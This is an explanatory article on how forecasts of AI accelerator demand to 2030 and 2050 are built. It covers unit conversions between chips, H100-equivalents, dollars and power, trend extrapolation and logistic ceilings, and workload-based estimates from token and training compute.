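# How forecasts of demand for AI accelerators to 2030 and 2050 are built

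## What an accelerator forecast measures

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Forecasts of demand for accelerators estimate how many of these chips the world will want, buy and power in a future year, most often 2030 and sometimes 2050. Forecasters may measure demand in chips, computing power, money or electricity, so two forecasts that look far apart can describe the same number of chips.

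Few companies make or buy accelerators. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all the leading-edge ones, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. The same chip can therefore appear as a sale in Nvidia's accounts, as capital spending in Microsoft's and as a cloud bill in OpenAI's, and a forecaster who adds the three counts it three times.

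Chip makers and their suppliers use the forecasts to decide how much factory capacity to build. Utilities use them to plan power stations and lines, and investors use them to value the companies involved. Government bodies follow them too. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), for example, used Epoch AI's data to chart planned AI computing clusters through 2030. Other users want to know how fast AI itself will improve. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that AI would draw 60 GW worldwide by December 2027. That figure apparently covers whole facilities, since the supplement compares the American part with the country's generating capacity.

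### Units and conversions

Five units are in common use: chips, H100-equivalents, dollars, gigawatts (GW) and terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

A count of chips is the easiest measure to picture but the hardest to interpret, because accelerators differ so much in performance. Analysts therefore express each chip as a multiple of the H100, the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20, which the company weakened to meet American rules on exports to China, counts as 0.15 of an H100.

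The table shows how much the conversion rates vary. The power and price of each chip come from Epoch AI's January 2026 production data, and the other two columns come from dividing Epoch AI's totals.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents per chip | Maximum chip power | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 W | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 W | $25,000 | $25,000 |
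| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 400 W | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 750 W | $12,500 | $9,500 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 225 W | $2,700 | $13,600 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 380 W | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 500 W | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 400 W | $15,000 | $42,400 |

A billion dollars buys 40,000 H100-equivalents at the H100's price and nearly 230,000 at the TPU v6e's. Much of that gap comes from how the prices are defined. The Nvidia and AMD prices are what outside customers pay, including profit margin, while the Google price is what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, for a chip Google designed itself. Nvidia's margin is large. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. A forecaster who converts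 total spending into chips at Nvidia's prices will count too few if Google's and Amazon's own designs gain market share.

Dollar forecasts also differ in which costs they include. In one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, an H100 server with eight GPUs sold for about 38% more than the GPUs alone. Capital spending on a data centre also covers networking, buildings and power equipment. The same amount of "AI spending" can therefore imply very different numbers of chips, depending on which of these costs the forecaster counts.

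The H100-equivalent has its own weakness because it is based on specifications, and a chip in use can fall well short of them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) argues that running a model takes memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* allows for these and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the count of 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast of H100-equivalents is therefore a forecast of peak arithmetic, and the work each unit can do is still changing.

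Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate of electricity use at a given moment, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the total used over a period. A load of 1 GW that runs all year consumes 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Grid planners need figures in gigawatts because they must be able to meet the highest load, but energy agencies usually publish terawatt-hours.

Going from annual electricity to chips takes three steps. Suppose an agency expects AI data centres to use 100 TWh in some year.

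1. Divide by the hours in a year: 100 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 11.4 GW, the average power the data centres draw.
2. Estimate the facility's draw for each chip. Epoch AI puts a current accelerator at around 1,000 W under full load. Cooling, other server parts and losses roughly double that, so each chip accounts for 2,000 W at the facility.
3. Divide: 11.4 GW ÷ 2,000 W = 5.7 million chips.

The answer assumes that every chip runs at full draw day and night. If the chips averaged 80% of full draw, the same electricity would supply 7.1 million of them. It would supply 8.2 million H100s running at their full 700 W. The calculation also needs a figure for AI's electricity use alone, but energy agencies mostly report all data centres together, including those that serve web pages and store files. In one scenario that Our World in Data describes, data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030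 and AI centres account for about half of that, so a reader would have to roughly halve the total before estimating the number of accelerators.

The amount of computing power that a gigawatt supports also changes from year to year. OpenAI, the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its data centre power over several years, reported about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into roughly 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. These figures imply about 1.9 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts in 2025. A forecaster who applies the 2025 rate to a gigawatt forecast for 2030 assumes that chips will stop becoming more efficient.

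### Demand and shipments

Demand is the quantity that buyers would purchase at a given price. Shipments are the quantity they receive, which is less than demand when makers cannot fill every order. Accelerators have been in short supply for some time, and leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. The tightest constraint in late 2025 was probably high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in an accelerator. An executive at Micron, one of the three main makers of this memory, called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the business.

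It is hard to infer demand from sales when factories can't make as many chips as buyers want. Suppose buyers would take 14 million chips this year at the going price, but factories can make only 10 million, so sales are 10 million. If demand slips to 13 million next year while factories expand to make 13 million, sales rise by 30% even though demand fell. An analyst who extends that sales curve is projecting the growth of factory capacity, and the curve leaves out the 4 million chips that buyers wanted in the first year but could not get.

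Government rules can also keep sales below demand. When the United States blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia lost a product that had made up about 13% of its AI computing hardware sales, though nothing suggests that Chinese buyers had stopped wanting it.

Prices can help to reveal a shortage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as one would expect if demand exceeded supply. But a shortage in the overall market does not extend to every product. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) reports that demand for AMD's MI325X was unexpectedly weak in the first half of 2025. Sales of that chip were therefore a fair measure of demand.

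### The stock and annual purchases

Some forecasts give the stock, meaning all the accelerators installed and working at a given time. Others give annual purchases. A utility cares about the stock, because the stock draws the power; a chip maker lives on purchases. One identity connects them:

annual purchases = growth of the stock + retirements

If a stock of 100 chips grows to 200 in the first year and 250 in the second, with no retirements, purchases are 100 in the first year and 50 in the second. The maker's sales halve even though the number of chips in use and the electricity needed to run them both increase. If 10 chips wear out or become uneconomic each year, purchases are 110 and then 60. If the stock then stays at 250, purchases fall to the number needed to replace retired chips, which depends on how long chips last.

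A forecast of the stock in 2030 therefore does not determine how many chips companies will buy that year, because purchases also depend on the size of the stock a year earlier. Not counting replacements, companies need 50 new chips if the stock grows from 200 to 250 during the year, but only 10 if it grows from 240 to 250.

Both sides of the identity must also be in the same unit. A company that replaces an A100 with a TPU v7 keeps the same number of chips but adds about two H100-equivalents of computing power. Replacement alone can therefore keep the stock of computing power growing for years after the number of chips levels off.

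### The world stock today

Epoch AI's sales database, last updated in late November 2026, gives forecasts a starting point. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators, with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. The two totals match only because millions of weaker chips, such as the TPU v5e, happen to offset newer ones that are each more than twice as powerful as an H100. Companies had bought about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, the rate Li reports, it would reach roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

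Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips shipped by late 2025 and over 66% of their computing power. In the last quarter of 2025, the most recent with a full breakdown, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total, and Google 976,000, or 22%, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. AMD and Amazon had about 5% each and Huawei 3%. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's, although the number of chips rose by only 65%, to about 800,000. Google's share of computing power may still have hardly changed, because world sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, they would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter, and Google's 2 million would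 again be 22%.

None of these companies regularly publishes how many accelerators it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers, mostly from financial accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter ($102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025). Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. Huang has given totals, excluding China, that can be used to check the results: 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the Blackwell generation by October 2025. Epoch AI's model produces 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's statement, so the Blackwell figure, which is about 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the size of the error.

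The evidence is thinner for other makers. To count TPUs, Epoch AI takes Broadcom's revenue from custom accelerators (65% to 70% of its AI revenue, according to Broadcom), estimates Google's share and divides by a price based on the cost of parts plus Broadcom's margin. AMD does not usually report its accelerators separately from its other data centre chips, so the AMD model relies on a few disclosures, chiefly that accelerator revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. Financial accounts were of little help for Amazon, so Josh You and colleagues started with two data centre campuses that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, judged that these were around half of the total, and settled on 2 to 3 million. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips, from the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI chose a figure near the top of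 that range. In most of Epoch AI's published ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

The database counts chips delivered, which exceed the number in operation because installation takes time. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then; if it takes six, about 12 million were. Epoch AI subtracts nothing for retirements because it reasons that recent purchases far outnumber the old chips that may have been retired. That reasoning holds while sales are growing fast but would fail if they levelled off. Company accounts also lag behind shipments. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had started shipping its newest generation, Rubin, by late October 2026. The company's latest accounts at that point, for the quarter that ended in July, showed no Rubin sales.

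Published figures for the stock's electrical power differ by a factor of two or more, mainly because some cover only the chips and others the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents and over 10 GW. That power figure is the maximum sustained draw of each chip times the number of chips, and it excludes the rest of the server, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Less than half of the electricity in an AI data centre reaches the chips (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026), so the same stock needs over 20 GW at the facility level. Scaling these figures to the 31 million H100-equivalents of mid-2026 gives about 20 GW for the chips and 40 GW for the facilities. Both are probably somewhat high, since newer chips use less power per operation. Ostrovsky's estimate for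 that date is "tens of gigawatts".

Confusing a chip's rated power with the facility power needed to run it doubles or halves the answer. Twenty gigawatts of facility power can run about 14 million H100s, at 1,400 W each including overheads. Dividing the same 20 GW by the 700 W on the chip's specification sheet gives 29 million.

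## Extending past growth

The simplest way to forecast accelerators is to measure how fast sales have grown and assume that they will keep growing at that rate. If sales start at S₀ and multiply by g each year, sales after t years are

S = S₀ × g^t

To estimate g, analysts plot the logarithm of past sales against time. Growth at a constant percentage makes a straight line on such a plot, so they fit the best straight line and read g from its slope. The doubling time in months follows from g:

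doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Sales that grow 2.5-fold a year double every 9.1 months, and sales that grow 3.3-fold a year double every 7.0 months. Extending past growth requires no theory of why companies buy chips, but it assumes that the factors behind that growth will continue to have the same combined effect.

### Two fits to the same sales data

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to its estimates of the computing power of chips sold each quarter since the start of 2022. The trend showed growth of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gave a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

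The gap looks small until it compounds. Four more years at each rate give

3.3⁴ = 119 and 2.5⁴ = 39

World sales were probably about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If growth continued at the slower rate, sales would reach 350 million in the same quarter of 2030. At the faster rate, which differs only in the starting year used to measure past growth, they would reach 1.1 billion.

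The January estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold growth per year, or 53-fold to 283-fold over four years. The October rate lies outside that interval. The interval reflects how far individual quarters stray from a single straight line, but does not account for changes in the underlying growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed for the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A trend line that starts in 2022 averages that surge with the slower growth since.

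Nvidia is the only maker with data for all four years, so its sales give the most consistent view. Each figure in the table is the total across chip models in Epoch AI's quarterly data, except the last, which is the 2.96 million already given for late 2025.

| Nvidia sales, H100-equivalents | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | 74,000 | 343,000 | 832,000 | 2.37 million |
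| Growth on a year earlier | – | 4.6× | 2.4× | 2.9× |
| Fourth quarter | 77,000 | 450,000 | 1.24 million | 2.96 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | – | 5.8× | 2.8× | 2.4× |

Both pairs of rows show the surge of 2023. After that, growth appears to have picked up again in 2025 when measured by third quarters, but to have kept slowing when measured by fourth quarters. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

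Gaps in the data also pushed the January rate up somewhat. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. These companies accounted for 25% of sales in the first quarter of that year, so including them raised the quarter's total by a third without any chip maker selling more. Epoch AI expected little effect on the growth rate because the three companies made less than 10% of chips at that point. Their share of all the computing power sold up to March 2024 was about 9%, but the trend line is fitted to quarterly sales.

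The rate of 2.5 is the better of the two for a forecast to 2030, because it draws on more recent quarters and leaves out a surge that began from very low sales. It still rests on less than three years of data.

Both rates also describe shipments, which have fallen short of demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) extended supply growth of 3.4-fold a year to 2032 and compared it with the growth in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year. Four years at that rate would mean 10,000-fold growth, more than 250 times the result of extending chip sales at 2.5-fold a year. Neither trend is a clean measure of demand for chips, because tokens from a small, efficient model take far less computing than tokens from a large one.

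### The largest machines

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, applied the same method to individual machines. They gathered public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, including only those that stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They fitted their trends to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

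One forecast starts with xAI's Colossus, the leading machine of March 2025, and compounds each of its features at the matching annual growth rate. Colossus had 200,000 chips, and chip counts were growing 1.6-fold a year, so five years of growth gives 200,000 × 1.6⁵, or about 2.1 million.

| Feature | Growth per year (90% interval) | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading machine, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
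| Performance, in H100-equivalents | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Number of chips | 1.6× (1.5–1.8) | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | 1.9× (1.8–2.1) | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power, whole facility | 2.0× (1.6–2.2) | 300 MW | 9 GW |

Dividing the rows by one another shows what kind of chip the projection requires. Each chip in the 2030 machine would do the work of ten H100s, account for $100,000 of hardware and need 4.5 kilowatts at the facility, compared with $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip for Colossus. Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and the money could probably be found, but expected power to be the main obstacle.

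The projection applies the growth rate of the top ten machines to the chip count of the largest, which has grown more slowly. The highest chip count in any leading machine rose from 27,648 in January 2019, in the American government's Summit, to 200,000 in Colossus, or only 1.4-fold a year. Extending this slower rate from the same dataset nearly halves the forecast for 2030, from 2 million chips to about 1.1 million. The slower rate is cruder, because it is drawn from two machines rather than fitted to 57, and Summit was unusually large for its time.

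More recent data instead show faster growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the older trend. A site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW by Epoch AI's count. Extending Pilz and colleagues' trends to June 2026 gives 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 MW.

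### From computing power to chips

The leading machine matters less to a chip maker than the number of chips the whole world buys. To judge whether a 2-million-chip machine was feasible, Pilz and colleagues estimated that annual production in 2030 would be between 7.4 million and 144 million chips. They took growth rates of 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year from earlier work on the limits to AI's growth, and applied them to two estimates of current output:

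- low: 2 million × 1.3⁵ = 7.4 million
- high: 4.5 million × 2⁵ = 144 million

The high figure wrongly starts from 4.5 million, which is a two-year total of 500,000 H100s in 2023 and an assumed 4 million in 2024. Starting from 4 million gives 128 million. Both calculations also compound for only five years from 2024, so they end in 2029. Adding a sixth year to reach 2030 makes the range 9.7 million to 256 million.

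Most of the spread in the forecast comes from the growth rates. The two starting points differ by a factor of about two, while five years of 2-fold instead of 1.3-fold annual growth makes the result nearly nine times as large. The starting points are also too low to represent all accelerators, because they cover only Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's data for 2024, which include TPUs, Trainium chips and weaker Nvidia models, add up to about 8.5 million accelerators.

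Converting a forecast of computing power into a number of chips requires an assumption about how fast chips improve. In the leading machines, growth came about equally from more chips and better ones, at 1.6-fold a year each. But between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the computing power sold worldwide rose 2.9-fold in Epoch AI's data, while the number of chips rose only 1.2-fold, from 2.25 million to 2.7 million. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier because its customers had moved to the much faster Blackwell generation.

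If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips sold in 2030 depends on how fast each chip improves. If each chip improves 1.6-fold a year, as in the leading machines, sales must grow 1.56-fold a year, from about 11 million chips in 2025 to roughly 100 million in 2030. If sales instead keep growing 1.2-fold a year, they reach 27 million, and each chip must improve 2.1-fold a year. The evidence for this lower figure is weak, because the 1.2-fold rate comes from a single year dominated by a change of chip generation.

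### Growth that slows

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so some forecasters build a slowdown into the formula. One way is to let the growth rate itself decline towards a floor:

r(t) = r_floor + (r_start − r_floor) × e^(−λt)

Here r is the annual growth rate and λ sets how quickly it falls. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) used this formula to project the speed of a single GPU in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, a study of whether remote data centres could steer cars. They started r at 64%, the annual rate at which Nvidia's chips improved between 2020 and 2025. They set a floor of 10% and chose λ = 0.15, so the gap between r and the floor halves every 4.6 years. Projected speed rises about 7-fold by 2030 and 56-fold by 2040, compared with 12-fold and nearly 1,700-fold if growth stayed at 64%.

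A forecaster can apply the same formula to world chip sales. With a starting growth rate of 150% a year (2.5-fold), a floor of 10% and λ = 0.15, sales grow 25-fold in four years, compared with 39-fold if the starting rate held constant. With λ = 0.30 they grow 17-fold. The forecaster has to choose both the floor and λ by making a judgement about the future.

The other common form is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

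S = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ S₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))

While sales are far below K, this formula is almost identical to S₀ × e^(kt), which does not contain K. Early data therefore determine k, the initial growth rate, but contain almost no information about the ceiling, K. The four curves in the table all pass through today's sales, set at 1, and initially grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's sales | Four years ago | Today | In four years | In eight years |
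|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 1 | 28 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 1 | 38 | 604 |
| No ceiling | 0.026 | 1 | 39 | 1,526 |

Four years ago, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differed by less than 1%, and even the curve with a ceiling of 10 was only about 10% higher than the others. The high end of published estimates of chip sales is often twice the low end, so no statistical test on those estimates could tell the curves apart. Eight years from now, the curves will differ by a factor of up to 150.

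Evidence about the ceiling on accelerator sales has to come from outside the sales data, for example from the capacity of chip factories, because the slowdown so far is a poor guide to it. In a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that sales have reached. Sales were growing sixfold a year in mid-2023, when they were around 300,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and 2.5-fold a year in 2025, when they were around 3 million a quarter. The logistic curve that matches both has a ceiling of about 6 million a quarter. But sales had already reached 4.5 million by the end of 2025 and, growing 2.5-fold a year, would have passed 6 million in the first half of 2026. The slowdown after 2023 was the end of a surge, which the fitted curve treats as the approach to a limit.

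### Extending the trend to 2050

Forecasters rarely extend a growth rate beyond the early 2030s because compounding it to 2050 would produce implausibly large figures. Pilz and colleagues stop at 2030, and Epoch AI's projection of computing supply stops at 2032.

If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of chips would grow at the same rate. Over the 24 years from mid-2026 to mid-2050, it would grow about 3.6 billion-fold, from 31 million H100-equivalents to about 10¹⁷. Chips would also become more efficient. Computing per watt in the leading supercomputers has risen 1.34-fold a year, and 24 years at that rate would cut the power needed per H100-equivalent about 1,100-fold. The chips alone would still draw around 60,000 terawatts, some 3,000 times the world's current total rate of energy use and more than a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their power draw would pass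 today's world energy use in about 2037.

Small differences in the growth rate also have large effects by 2050. Raising the rate from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold triples the forecast for 2030 but multiplies the forecast for 2050 by nearly 800. A declining growth rate gives less absurd totals but does not remove the problem. With the floor of 10% used above, sales in 2050 are about 9,500 times today's if λ is 0.15 and about 430 times if it is 0.30. Forecasters cannot choose between the two values of λ using sales since 2024, which show no statistically significant slowdown.

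## Estimating chips from the work AI does

A forecaster can also start from what people and companies will do with AI, work out how much arithmetic that takes, and divide by the arithmetic one chip can do. The consultancy BCG built such a forecast in 2024. Because the method does not start from sales, it can in principle capture demand that chip makers have not yet met. But it needs a figure for every kind of work that accelerators do, and AI companies publish few of these figures.

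Forecasters usually estimate chip demand from training, research and inference separately. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Research consists mostly of smaller runs that developers use to test ideas before committing to a full training run. Inference is running finished models for users.

### From tokens to chips

A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. The number of chips that inference needs follows from the number of tokens that the model reads and writes:

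chips = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. The operations per token are roughly twice the number of active parameters, because each parameter used to process a token contributes one multiplication and one addition. Many models activate only a small fraction of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, has a trillion parameters and activates about 32 billion.

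Suppose a billion people each use 50,000 tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters, and the chips run at 20% utilisation.

1. Tokens per second: 1 billion × 50,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 579 million.
2. Operations per second: 579 million × 2 × 100 billion = 1.16 × 10²⁰.
3. Useful speed of one H100: about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak × 20% = 2 × 10¹⁴.
4. Chips: 1.16 × 10²⁰ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁴ = 580,000, or about 0.6 million H100s.

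If each person's AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, used 10 million tokens a day, the estimate would rise 200-fold to 116 million H100s. Those chips would have nearly four times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by mid-2026.

Step 3 uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The H100-equivalent is based on the 8-bit peak, which is about twice the 16-bit peak, at 1,979 trillion operations per second (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). If the model ran in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the two answers would fall to 0.3 million and 58 million. A forecast that leaves out the number format could therefore be off by a factor of two.

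These figures are also daily averages. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, the first example needs 1.2 million chips to serve everyone without delay. The doubling applies only if the 20% describes chips while they are busy, because a 20% average over the whole day already includes the quiet hours. Companies can also spread work more evenly over the day. Anthropic has cut users' quotas at busy times and rewarded them for working at other times, and any developer can run experiments on chips that users leave idle at night.

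### Training and research

For a single training run, the forecaster divides the total number of operations by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Assuming 100 days of training at 40% utilisation, a run of this size would need about 145,000 H100s, or just over 1% of the computing power sold by mid-2025. Utilisation is usually higher in training than in inference because chips can process very large batches of text at once during training.

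The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), although data on closed models since early 2025 are sparse. Five more years at that rate would make the largest training run 3,125 times bigger, and it would need about 450 million H100s in mid-2030. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock at that point will be about 1.2 billion H100-equivalents, so that one run would occupy more than a third of it. If training compute grew fourfold a year instead, the run would occupy 12%.

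The computing power used for training cannot grow faster than the stock of chips for long. In Epoch AI's example, two developers together use 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their share rises to about 80% within five years because their computing power grows a third faster than the world's. Their growth would then have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless production sped up.

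Research has no equivalent formula, because the amount depends on how many ideas a company wants to test and can afford to. Forecasters instead scale up from the inference estimate, using the share of computing that leading developers devote to inference. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI. Research and training took a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. If inference takes half of all computing, the 580,000 inference chips in the example above imply a total of 1.16 million chips. If it takes 30%, the total is 1.9 million.

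A forecaster who uses a fixed split assumes that research grows at the same rate as use, but OpenAI's split changed within a single year. Research and use are also becoming harder to separate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. These agents perform inference for research, so a forecaster who counts their tokens as inference and then adds a share for research counts some of the work twice.

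### Checking the method against chips in use

Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion a month in May 2026, about 330 times as many. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI video, cites these company figures. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers together, or about 5 billion a second.

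Five billion tokens a second would be about 430,000 tokens a day for each of the billion users in the hypothetical example, well above the 50,000 assumed in the lower case. If traffic kept growing tenfold a year, as it has recently, daily use per person would reach the 10 million assumed in the agent case in less than a year and a half. Meta's 85,000 employees already average more than that. They used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 23 million a day each.

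The formula can also estimate how many chips today's traffic requires. At 20% utilisation, processing 5 billion tokens a second would take 5 million H100s with a model of 100 billion active parameters, but only 1.6 million with a model the size of Kimi K2.6. At least 12 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, more than twice the larger estimate.

Training and research explain part of the gap, and work outside the leading developers explains more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. Many of the other chips are used to select content for social media feeds, serve cloud customers or run smaller companies' models. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought about half of Meta's AI computing went to recommending posts and advertisements. A forecast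 based only on chatbots and agents omits all of this work.

A workload forecast that covers several industries can still be much too low because of what it omits. *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, a blog post by the investor itsericding, uses data to mid-2025 to add up the operations needed for language models, image and video generation, and self-driving vehicles, including training. It forecasts that total demand will rise from 12.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025 to about 154 × 10²⁷ in 2030. Meeting the 2030 demand would take about 24 million H100s at 20% utilisation, fewer than companies had already bought by mid-2026. The author expected growth in language models to slow as they ran short of new users, and so gave little weight to the possibility that existing users would hand far more work to agents.

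### Why peak speed mismeasures inference

In inference, a chip often spends more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic, but the workload formula treats arithmetic as the only limit. A language model first processes all the input tokens together, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. They must also fetch the KV cache, which stores the results of processing the earlier text.

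Serving many users together spreads the cost of fetching the parameters. Epoch AI worked through the timing for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that receives requests of 8,000 input tokens and returns 1,000 tokens to each user. For B users at once, the two kinds of work take

- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack can move data and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. With 100 users, moving data takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, which leaves the arithmetic units idle 84% of the time. Arithmetic becomes the slower one only at about 870 users. With 25,000 input tokens per request, this happens at 130 users, because longer inputs add arithmetic faster than they add data movement.

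This calculation uses the speeds on the specification sheet, but when Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. A utilisation figure from one forecast is hard to reuse in another because the same chip's utilisation can vary widely with its memory, the number of simultaneous users and the length of their requests.

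The length of requests matters a great deal for agents, which feed the results of each step into the next. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, Nvidia, 2026) cites data showing that agent workloads consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to inputs of 128,000. Most of this 40-fold difference comes from processing the longer inputs. If input tokens count too, the totals are 180 billion and about 65 billion a second, less than a threefold difference. A forecaster who takes token counts from one source and chip speeds from another has to check that both include input.

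Even a consistent count of tokens can overstate the arithmetic that chips do. At each step, most of an agent's input is text that the model has already processed, and SemiAnalysis describes how servers store the earlier results and reuse them. The provider may count those tokens again, although the chips do little new arithmetic for them. The stored results take up memory, so agents shift demand towards chips with more memory.

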